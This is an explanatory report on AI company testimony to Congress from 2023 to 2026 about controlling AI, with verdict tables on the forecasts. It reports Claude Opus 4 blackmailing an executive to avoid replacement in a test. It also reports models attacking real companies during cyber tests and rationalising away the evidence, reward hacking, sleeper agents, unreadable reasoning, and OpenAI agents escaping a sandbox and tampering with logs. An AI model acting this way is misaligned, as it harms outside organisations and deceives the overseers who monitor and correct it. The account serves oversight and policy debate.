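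People harmed by general-purpose AI may have to rely on ordinary liability law. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the AI Act. Responsibility is difficult to assign when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third uses it. A rule that puts all the risk on the user would offer little help to Hugging Face, which was attacked by a model that had no users outside OpenAI.

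## Anthropic's testimony: a company that said control was unsolved

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Sam Altman in May. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), he warned of "the current difficulty of controlling AI systems even where safety is prioritized". He said the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" but were "at least potentially real". Seven weeks later, Bill Dally of Nvidia told the same subcommittee that uncontrollable AI was science fiction.

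Amodei said under oath that Anthropic aimed to lead by example in developing techniques "to make AI systems safer and more controllable", and that its measures were "still far from perfect". These statements promised little, because a company can miss its aims and "more controllable" sets no specific standard. His forecasts were easier to prove wrong because they included dates.

### Three periods of risk

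Amodei divided the dangers of AI by when he expected them.

| Period | Main dangers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Bias, loss of privacy, misinformation | Already present, or about to be |
| Medium term | Misuse of AI that has become much better at science and engineering, especially to make biological weapons | In two to three years, so from mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Long term | Autonomous AI that people struggle to control, and in the extreme case a threat to humanity | No date in writing; he told senators it would come after the medium-term risks, but perhaps not long after |

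He based these dates on the pace of progress. He wrote that an AI system's power was roughly the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying his figures gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 180 to 8,000 times over three years. This calculation measures what goes into an AI system and does little to predict exactly what the system will be able to do. But it explains why he urged senators to make policy for the AI that would exist in two or three years.

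The biological forecast also drew on six months of research with biosecurity experts, in which Anthropic found that the AI of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, AI could fill in all of them within two to three years. At the end of the hearing he told Senator Josh Hawley to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record.

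### What he said about predicting a model's behaviour

Anthropic trained Claude with a method it calls constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles, such as not generating misinformation. A copy of the model then judges whether an answer follows them, and training favours the answers that do. "It doesn't mean the model will follow the principles," Amodei told Senator Richard Blumenthal.

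Amodei also said it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, and that wide release "is what creates the risk". When Blumenthal asked about requiring a way to terminate AI systems, Amodei agreed. He expected that "at least once, and unfortunately, perhaps repeatedly", companies would test a model and wrongly conclude that it was safe, so they needed a way to recall or modify it.

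He also said that a company could monitor and change a model it ran itself, but that after an uncontrolled release the model was "entirely out of your hands". Meta's witness was much vaguer about this in the House of Lords that November.

Blumenthal brought up Auto-GPT, free software that turned a chatbot into a crude agent. Amodei saw little danger in it yet, but called it a possible "taste of the future". He wanted future tests to measure whether autonomous systems could escape control. He did not warn the senators that one might escape during the tests.

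### Russell and Bengio

The other two witnesses were academics: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Both said that nobody had solved the problem of control. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) called training on human feedback and Anthropic's own method, constitutional AI, "highly porous". Comparing them to nuclear reactors, he wrote that "they leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". He pointed out that nobody could guarantee that a model's rankings of its own answers would match people's.

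Russell proposed a kill switch that a company would have to use if its system broke into other computers or copied itself. The company would also have to take the system off the market until it could show the fault would not recur. He thought the threat of losing a product would give companies a strong reason to understand how their systems work.

*Unleashing the Power of AI* (2023) quotes Bengio as having told the senators in writing that no advanced system was "demonstrably safe against the risk of loss of control". In his spoken statement he listed four things governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it acts as intended, how capable it is, and how much it can affect. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but couldn't eliminate the risk. He also thought organisations developing defences against rogue AI should not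 be run for profit.

Some of what the academics said has not aged well. Russell wrote that language models had difficulty devising complex plans and still could not reliably add long numbers. That was a fair description in 2023, but AI has since passed those limits. His warnings about control did not depend on the limits lasting, and he told the senators that complacency was unwise because many groups were trying to overcome the limits.

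### Jack Clark and the blackmail test

Anthropic's next major appearance concerned competition with China. On 25 June 2025 Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the official transcript, shows that loss of control came up before he spoke. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army" and said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people knew it was safe. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, warned that people might lose control of very advanced AI and asked for a classified programme to measure that risk.

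Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the committee that AI systems "can carry out actions which are not intended by their creators." He gave an example from Anthropic's research:

1. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4, then the company's most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company.
2. They gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system.
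3. Other emails implied that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair.
4. In some scenarios, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in an attempt to avoid being replaced.

Clark said that models from every major AI laboratory behaved similarly. He added that the experiment was extreme and that this was "not yet a behavior we see in the real world".

Anthropic had published the full study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models, five days earlier. In the main blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, so these figures don't estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Still, members who heard "in some scenarios"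 were unlikely to guess that the rate was as high as 96 percent.

Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in about 55 percent of runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, compared with about 7 percent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may therefore look safer than it is.

Clark told the committee that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China." The blackmail study does not support that contrast, since Claude chose blackmail more often than DeepSeek's model did. Clark had better evidence about misuse. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, which refused only four. Two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13, so they still answered about half. This is a real difference, but it concerns what a model will do for a dangerous user, while the blackmail study tested what a model might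 do to its own user.

Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should worry that an AI might use his bank information against him. According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the hearing, Clark said no, because Anthropic publishes such research. Publishing a fault helps others study it but does not remove it from the model. Dunn also asked about "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a particular cue appeared. Clark said testing could help, and Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better".

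Later exchanges with Congress focused less on loss of control. In September 2025 Clark said in written answers to Representative Seth Moulton, who had asked about military AI, that Anthropic was building its systems to be "reliable, interpretable, and steerable". In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Amodei to a hearing on cybersecurity after attackers used Claude in an espionage campaign. In December Tarun Chhabra (2025), also of Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that if senators remembered one point, it should be how much China's access to advanced chips matters.

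### Anthropic's models enter other companies' systems

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

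In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target appeared to be real |
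|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to get further into one company | Wrote that this would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation |
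| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The three incidents took place in 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate covers all the runs reviewed, so it doesn't measure how often a model attacks after reaching a real company by mistake. In all six runs where a model is known to have done so, it attacked.

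The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting its search in late July, which suggests they weren't hard to find once somebody looked. The two organisations it had reached before publishing had not noticed the attacks either. Amodei had told the Senate that a company running its own model could monitor and change it. Anthropic had that power throughout, but it had not been checking these tests closely enough to use it.

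Meta disclosed a similar case. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Meta model was supposed to attack a fictitious company but broke into a real one with the same name. Meta said that Irregular had mistakenly allowed the model to reach the internet. Irregular said it had resolved the issues and was developing new standards for safe testing.

Amodei had good reason to recommend third-party testing in 2023, because a company may judge its own models too generously. But an outside tester is another possible source of mistakes, and a single mistake can affect several developers if they use the same tester. Anthropic acknowledged that either it or Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the runs as they happened, and said it was approaching the repairs as if it were solely responsible.

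Russell proposed that companies withdraw any system that broke into other computers, and two of these three were named Claude models. Anthropic had run them without the safeguards it normally adds before general release, and said that those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Whether Russell's rule would have applied depends on whether "system" means the underlying model or the finished product. Anthropic paused its tests, but its accounts of the response do not mention withdrawing either model.

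### A second explanation, a month later

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault was in the test environment, not the models' behaviour. It emphasised that no model had pursued a goal of its own or deliberately tried to escape.

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the incidents also involved two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in earlier system cards. The later account of the incidents is more convincing because a mistaken belief explains why Opus 4.7 began its attacks, but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

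In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In one of them, mentioned earlier, it used invented online profiles to pressure a software developer. This fell short of blackmail but was much closer to it than any real-world behaviour Clark had been able to describe to Congress.

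Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is part of the cause, since models can cheat in some of the artificial environments where they train. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of this. By spring it was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. It stopped changes for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

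Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible to see how much this affected its behaviour. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, and it was willing to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Developers can therefore improve control by finding and fixing bad training environments, although Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of misaligned behaviour.

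After the incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that can block an attempted escape in real time and alert a person. It also asked testers to give models instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), since a description can be wrong.

### Checking the forecasts

By mid-2026, the end of Amodei's two-to-three-year period, AI had become much better at science and engineering. In May 2026, it disproved an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture. His concern about cyber misuse was also justified. The House Committee on Homeland Security wrote in November 2025 that attackers had manipulated tools based on Claude to automate "substantial portions" of a sophisticated espionage campaign.

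The biological forecast is harder to judge. Clark reported that Anthropic's February 2025 model scored about 50 out of 100 on a group of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, and that its successor in May scored over 80. Claude also did better than human experts on the hardest questions in another test. But making a weapon also takes laboratory skill and materials. Amodei's forecast was about what would happen without safeguards, and Anthropic and other developers have added some. So neither the high test scores nor the absence of a known attack shows whether he was right.

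Dario Amodei underestimated how soon autonomous AI would cause serious problems. He expected serious control problems to come after the medium-term risks, but by April 2026, two years and nine months after he testified, Anthropic's own models were breaking into companies.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety measures are far from perfect (Amodei, 2023) | Held | Russell criticised its main method at the same hearing, and later incidents exposed further weaknesses |
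| Some models will pass their tests and then prove unsafe (Amodei, 2023) | Held | OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did so in 2025 |
| AI may be much better at science and engineering in two to three years (Amodei, 2023) | Held | It was solving research problems in mathematics by mid-2026 |
| Without safeguards, AI may supply every missing step for a biological weapon by then (Amodei, 2023) | Untestable | Companies added safeguards, and test scores cannot settle the question |
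| AI may become harder to control as it gains autonomy (Amodei, 2023) | Held | Agents from several companies broke into outside systems in 2026 |
| Blackmail by AI is not yet something seen in the real world (Clark, 2025) | Held for 2025 | Anthropic had found it only in experiments |
| "We can manage it at home" (Clark, 2025) | Held in part | American companies could stop their models, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not notice the break-ins as they happened |
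| Powerful AI could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 (Clark, 2025) | Held in part | AI has advanced a great deal since 2025, as he predicted, but his phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" gives no test |

### Candour or self-interest?

Amodei's testimony has aged better than most company witnesses' testimony, and some of it went against Anthropic's interests. He wanted Congress to require every new model to pass safety tests before release, and said this might slow AI development substantially. He also supported a duty to report failures. Anthropic has kept to some of this. It looked for its own incidents and published them, and in August 2026 it called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate the pace of development.

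The warnings also helped Anthropic. On the morning of the 2023 hearing, Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) described Anthropic as "known for being slow and careful". The company's main policy requests, for tighter control of chips and caution about releasing large open models, would have hampered some of its competitors. Clark told the House committee in 2025 that American companies could use safety to win customers, as carmakers had with airbags and seat belts. When Hawley cited reports in 2023 that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent, Amodei said that sounded broadly correct.

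Amodei anticipated the question of why a company so worried about AI was building it. He gave three reasons: the benefits could be profound, giving up would hand the technology to adversaries, and a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safety techniques and warn others. These are serious arguments, but they don't make clear what evidence of risk would have justified Anthropic stopping. Greater danger makes it seem more important to have a careful company at the frontier, and staying there means building more capable models. On the tests of dangerous knowledge about pandemic pathogens that Clark described, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80, while the updated DeepSeek model scored about 22.

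A warning can be both sincere and useful to the speaker. Amodei's motives do not affect whether he was right, but they matter when a legislator has to decide how to respond. If a witness says that AI is dangerous and describes his company's precautions in detail, a legislator could easily conclude that this company, at least, has the danger under control. Amodei never said so, and repeatedly told the senators that his methods were imperfect. Clark came closer when he wrote that the research on sleeper agents showed that some risks were hard to test for, "which underscores a need for trust in AI model developers."

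That conclusion doesn't follow, because even an honest developer may miss a hidden fault that is hard to detect. The same research is a better argument for letting outsiders examine models and records, and Clark asked Congress to pay for more government testing. Hawley made a related point to Amodei in 2023, saying that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. Mowshowitz criticised Clark for trying to reassure Dunn at all, and argued that he was holding back how serious the situation was.

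Legislators can use the 2026 incidents to check how far Anthropic's openness extends. The company published a detailed account and said it was planning an independent review by METR, but it did not give Congress the logs that Representative Greg Casar had requested. Casar (2026) also complained that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year its models had acted outside their authorised containers during internal use.

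## OpenAI before Congress, 2025 to 2026: from testimony to letters

On 8 May 2025, Sam Altman testified to Congress for the first time since 2023, when he asked senators to license the most powerful AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked him how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI" would be. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

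After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress had many more questions for him, this time about control. OpenAI's public answers came mostly in writing, which let the company choose what to leave out.

### What Altman rejected in 2025

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz opened the hearing by offering a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe". In a later question to Altman, he described prior approval as the European way and mentioned SB 1047, a failed California AI safety bill.

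Altman argued that America's influence depends on people around the world wanting its products. He said that if rules limited American companies' access to data, chips or computing power, people would use better products from elsewhere. He was "nervous about standards being set too early", but was happy for government to adopt standards once the industry had worked them out.

In 2023 Altman proposed a licensing agency that could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*). He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, which is a form of prior approval.

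Both of the examples Cruz warned Altman about were milder than what Altman had once proposed to the Senate. The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get government permission before releasing them. Mowshowitz describes SB 1047 as requiring developers to disclose that they were training a frontier model, share their safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophe.

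Altman still supported some regulation in 2025. When Senator Brian Schatz said that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval and asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman replied, "No. I think some policy is good." He also told Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulating according to risk made sense to him. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, overstated Altman's opposition by writing that he was trying to block regulation "at every turn".

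### Possible reasons for the change

The kindest explanation is that Altman was objecting only to a "heavy handed" process, the words Cruz used in his question, and almost anyone would object to that. But Altman did not distinguish such a process from his own licensing plan, even when Schatz gave him a good opportunity.

Altman's explanation to Schatz was that he had changed his mind. He said he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works, but he didn't say what he had learned.

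Competition with China had also become more prominent. Altman told Cruz that American models were the best, but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". A delay before each release does more harm in a close race. This is a serious argument against slow approval, though China was already a competitor in 2023.

The mood in Washington had also changed, and Mowshowitz's main guess is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with that mood. Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023 and believed him then, now calls him "phenomenal at reading the room". Marcus points out that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was asking the Senate for regulation.

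Brad Smith of Microsoft moved in the same direction. In 2023 he wanted licensed data centres for AI that controlled critical infrastructure. Testifying beside Altman in 2025, he agreed with him and warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels". The similar change by executives of two closely linked companies suggests that politics and business mattered at least as much as anything Altman had learned privately. OpenAI had also become a much larger business. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reports that nearly a fifth of its staff worked in sales, and that half of those who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024.

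OpenAI changed direction again in September 2026. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This is closer to Altman's position in 2023, when he told senators that he preferred a threshold based on capabilities. The July attack gave OpenAI a good reason to reconsider. So did the AI laws that several states were passing, since a single national law is simpler for a company to follow. "Mandatory" regulation could also mean something much weaker than a licence, such as a duty to publish test results.

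### Safety at the 2025 hearing

Goldman writes that Altman mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023 but that it was absent from his 2025 testimony. When Klobuchar asked about AI models making things up, Altman said the problem was getting much better but was not solved, and that "users are smart" and understand when to rely on a model. This resembled his 2023 argument that people control GPT-4 through how they use it.

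He was more cautious about people relying on AI for emotional support. He told Senator Bernie Moreno, unprompted, that this was new, not all bad, and something to "watch very carefully". His answer did not mention one example of what could go wrong, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had withdrawn less than two weeks earlier.

When Senator John Hickenlooper asked about independent safety evaluations, Altman answered, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that OpenAI already used them. Independent evaluators did test its models, but the events of 2026 raised the question of how much OpenAI would let them see.

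### Private meetings and public letters

In late July 2026, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, reports that Warner's spokesperson confirmed the plan but would not give the agenda. A private meeting lets a company discuss security flaws that it shouldn't publish, but it also leaves the public with no statement to check later.

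In a 31 July letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), other members asked OpenAI for a briefing. They were worried that its models had overcome the controls on them and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time.

On 10 August Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led two longer letters, one to OpenAI and one to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counts 29 signatures on the OpenAI letter and 22 on the Anthropic letter. *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Representative Casar, 2026) lists the Anthropic signatories, all of whom had also signed the OpenAI letter, so 29 people signed in total. Some coverage added the two counts and reported 51 House Democrats.

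The letter to OpenAI, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), contained 23 numbered questions, many with several parts. One concerned a decision OpenAI had made five months before the attack. The members wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI released a model it rated as high risk for cybersecurity, but left out safeguards against misalignment that its own Preparedness Framework prescribed, on the grounds that the model could not work independently for long periods. They said OpenAI had admitted that same month that it lacked robust tests of this ability.

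The members also cited a report that Altman was about to preview OpenAI's most powerful model at the White House "for approval". This suggests that some government review before release was already taking place, little more than a year after Altman had called prior approval disastrous. However, the members' only source was the press, and an informal preview is much less than a licence.

### What OpenAI's reply left out

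OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar called the reply "insufficient" in a second letter (Representative Casar's office, 2026). The table combines his description of the reply with the account OpenAI published on 26 August.

| What the House members asked | What OpenAI had provided by 2 September |
|---|---|
| Will it publish the agents' logs? | No; it referred them to its own reports and those of outside investigators |
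| When did the agents act, and when did OpenAI notice? | A detailed public timeline |
| Has it paused training? | In part: it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| How often had its models reached the internet without permission? | A footnote about earlier activity in May and June, with no count |
| Had monitoring systems been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters reported? | No answer |
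| How had it rated these models' risks before the test? | No answer |
| Will it guarantee that this cannot happen again? | No answer |

OpenAI had good reason not to publish everything, because raw logs of a successful attack could contain working attack methods and stolen passwords. But it could have offered the logs to a committee in confidence, and disclosing the number of earlier incidents would not help an attacker.

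OpenAI's silence on a guarantee is easier to defend, because no developer can honestly promise that its agents will never escape again. Such a promise would repeat Bill Dally's mistake of saying "never". OpenAI could have answered frankly that it can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

Casar also criticised the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. He said OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access, covering only 26 June to 13 July. They could not examine the first message boards in May or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter, which relied on a newspaper report, had put the period covered at only one week. On either account, the investigators could not establish how the behaviour began or everything the agents did.

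Representative Casar was no more satisfied with Anthropic's answers. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by his office, he said the company had not fully answered most of his questions. He gave both companies until 15 September to respond again.

### The promise of automatic shutdown

OpenAI's main commitment on control was to build a system that can stop its agents without waiting for a person. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company described this work in its letter to Casar and Matsui. For now, OpenAI relies on its 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

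On 27 June, staff investigated an alert that they did not fully understand and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have to stop the test if such an alert were of the highest severity. Thirty minutes also seems short enough for an attack like the one in July, because OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning.

Automatic shutdown would help most with a faster attack, or with one that happens when nobody responds. It would also stop some harmless work by mistake, so engineers would be under pressure to make it less sensitive. It can respond only to what the monitors detect. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, but this monitoring becomes less useful if a model's reasoning is misleading or unreadable.

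OpenAI decides for itself when to use these controls. Constantin contrasts this with the EU, where since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. That power would have done little in July, because OpenAI had never put the main model responsible on the market.

In its August account, OpenAI wrote that AI companies have a duty to ensure that their systems "always remain under meaningful human control", and admitted that its models' behaviour had fallen well short of where it wanted to be. OpenAI did not explain how this duty fits with fully automatic shutdown, but the two are compatible if people set the rules and decide whether to restart.

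| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A heavy-handed approval process would be disastrous (Altman, 2025) | Untestable | Congress has not created one, and he gave no measure of disaster |
| OpenAI already uses independent safety evaluations (Altman, 2025) | Held in part | Outsiders test its main models, but OpenAI limited what they could examine after the July attack |
| Without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls (OpenAI, 2026) | Held | Its own agents did so |
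| OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems (2026) | Untestable | It gave an end goal but no date |

### Senator Hawley's investigation

Senator Josh Hawley, who had questioned Altman in 2023, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

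OpenAI had more reason to be careful when answering Hawley than when answering Casar. Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee, while Casar belonged to the minority party and wrote on behalf of individual members. A lie in response to Hawley's inquiry would therefore be more likely to be a crime, even without an oath.

Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting problems. CyberScoop reports that he also accused the company of withholding important details from its technical report. OpenAI's timeline supports part of his criticism, since one of its teams had noticed unauthorised activity in late May, before the tests resumed in July.

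Whether this was reckless depends on who knew what. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. If so, its staff failed to share a warning, which is negligent but different from knowingly ignoring a danger. Outsiders cannot easily check this without the internal messages, which a Senate investigation could request.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on what it had learned and changed, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). In the same article, Senator Bernie Sanders, who was proposing to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, said that AI companies' leaders publicly admitted that the technology "is escaping their control". This goes further than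 OpenAI, which had called the attack a "warning shot" and said that its models could allow a real loss of control without proper safeguards.

### The hearing without Altman

On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Hawley said Altman had declined to attend, so the senators could not ask him why OpenAI had restarted the tests or withheld the logs. They heard instead from a former OpenAI researcher, a law professor, a specialist in industrial security and people who evaluate AI.

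Chris Painter of METR told them that the agents first found ways to cheat on their test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs, as Liu reported. He described the attack on Hugging Face as "just an offshoot" of this effort. Log tampering is particularly serious for control because investigators use logs to reconstruct what an agent has done.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies what it calls scheming, when a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he argues that AI's abilities are improving faster than people's ability to align it. For example, when researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. This is strong evidence of growing ability, but it doesn't show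 how quickly methods of control are improving.

His exchange with Senator Ruben Gallego was more relevant to control. Gallego asked how far AI was from communicating in a way people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that they could not fully understand. He said another AI could be trained to translate it, but that would be "a very brittle solution". If such reasoning becomes common, it will weaken the monitoring that OpenAI's shutdown plans depend on.

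Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and keeping the model's reasoning readable to people. Apollo offers a monitoring product, so it could gain from some of these rules, just as company witnesses could gain from the policies they proposed.

Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and said he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he told senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave about a 50 percent chance that AI will carry out the whole research process by the end of 2028. He said people now act like managers of AI employees, but would then be "like the board of directors to a company composed entirely of AIs".

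A board can dismiss its managers, but it depends on what they tell it. Kokotajlo expected people in this position to rely on explanations written by AI as events sped up. They would still be in the loop, as Dally had promised in 2023, but might not understand what they were approving. Kokotajlo's date is a forecast that nobody can test yet, but the agents' attempts in July to tamper with their logs show why an AI's explanations need independent checks.

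Some of the evidence was about people misusing AI, not AI escaping control. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI guided a human attacker and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. Having a human in the loop offered no protection because that human was the attacker. The attack failed because the utility had taken the ordinary precaution of changing its default passwords.

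### What the senators made of liability

Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their agents cause, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it." *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he favoured treating AI developers like the makers of other products. He disagreed with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Altman had taken a somewhat similar position in 2023, when he told the Senate that companies should have "clear responsibility".

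Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Liu that existing law might already cover the OpenAI attack but that a clearer statute would be better. Liu's report of his views describes several routes:

- **Negligence.** The victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care.
- **Product liability.** State law may make a company responsible for harm from a defective product.
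- **Unfair or deceptive practices.** Federal and state authorities can act against a company that misleads or unfairly harms consumers.
- **Criminal law.** Many offences depend on proving what a person intended, which is difficult when an agent chose the action.

Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability for cases where an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so Ohm's rule would apply only if Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, legally counted as critical infrastructure. Otherwise, Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI had been careless or rely on another law.

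The senators disagreed on how far to restrict developers. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely. Cruz's 2025 argument about China was still influential, but some senators now weighed it against an attack that had already happened.

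### From assurances to legal evidence

On 29 September, the day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. The group alleges that the attack on Hugging Face broke the state's computer access law, and it wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Liu reports that OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

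Companies could be held liable for their assurances under the laws against deceptive practices that Ohm mentioned. Unlike a prosecutor in a case about lying to Congress, an authority enforcing these laws generally does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive, only that it misled customers about something important. Testimony to senators is not advertising, but companies often make the same claims about testing and safeguards in documents that customers read.

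In a negligence case, OpenAI's past warnings could matter more than its reassurances, because a court may ask what harm the company should have foreseen. In 2023 Altman told senators that a model should have to pass a test of whether it could copy itself and escape "into the wild". OpenAI would struggle to argue now that nobody could have imagined an AI getting out. It could still argue that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. That defence is stronger for May than for July, because by July one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet.
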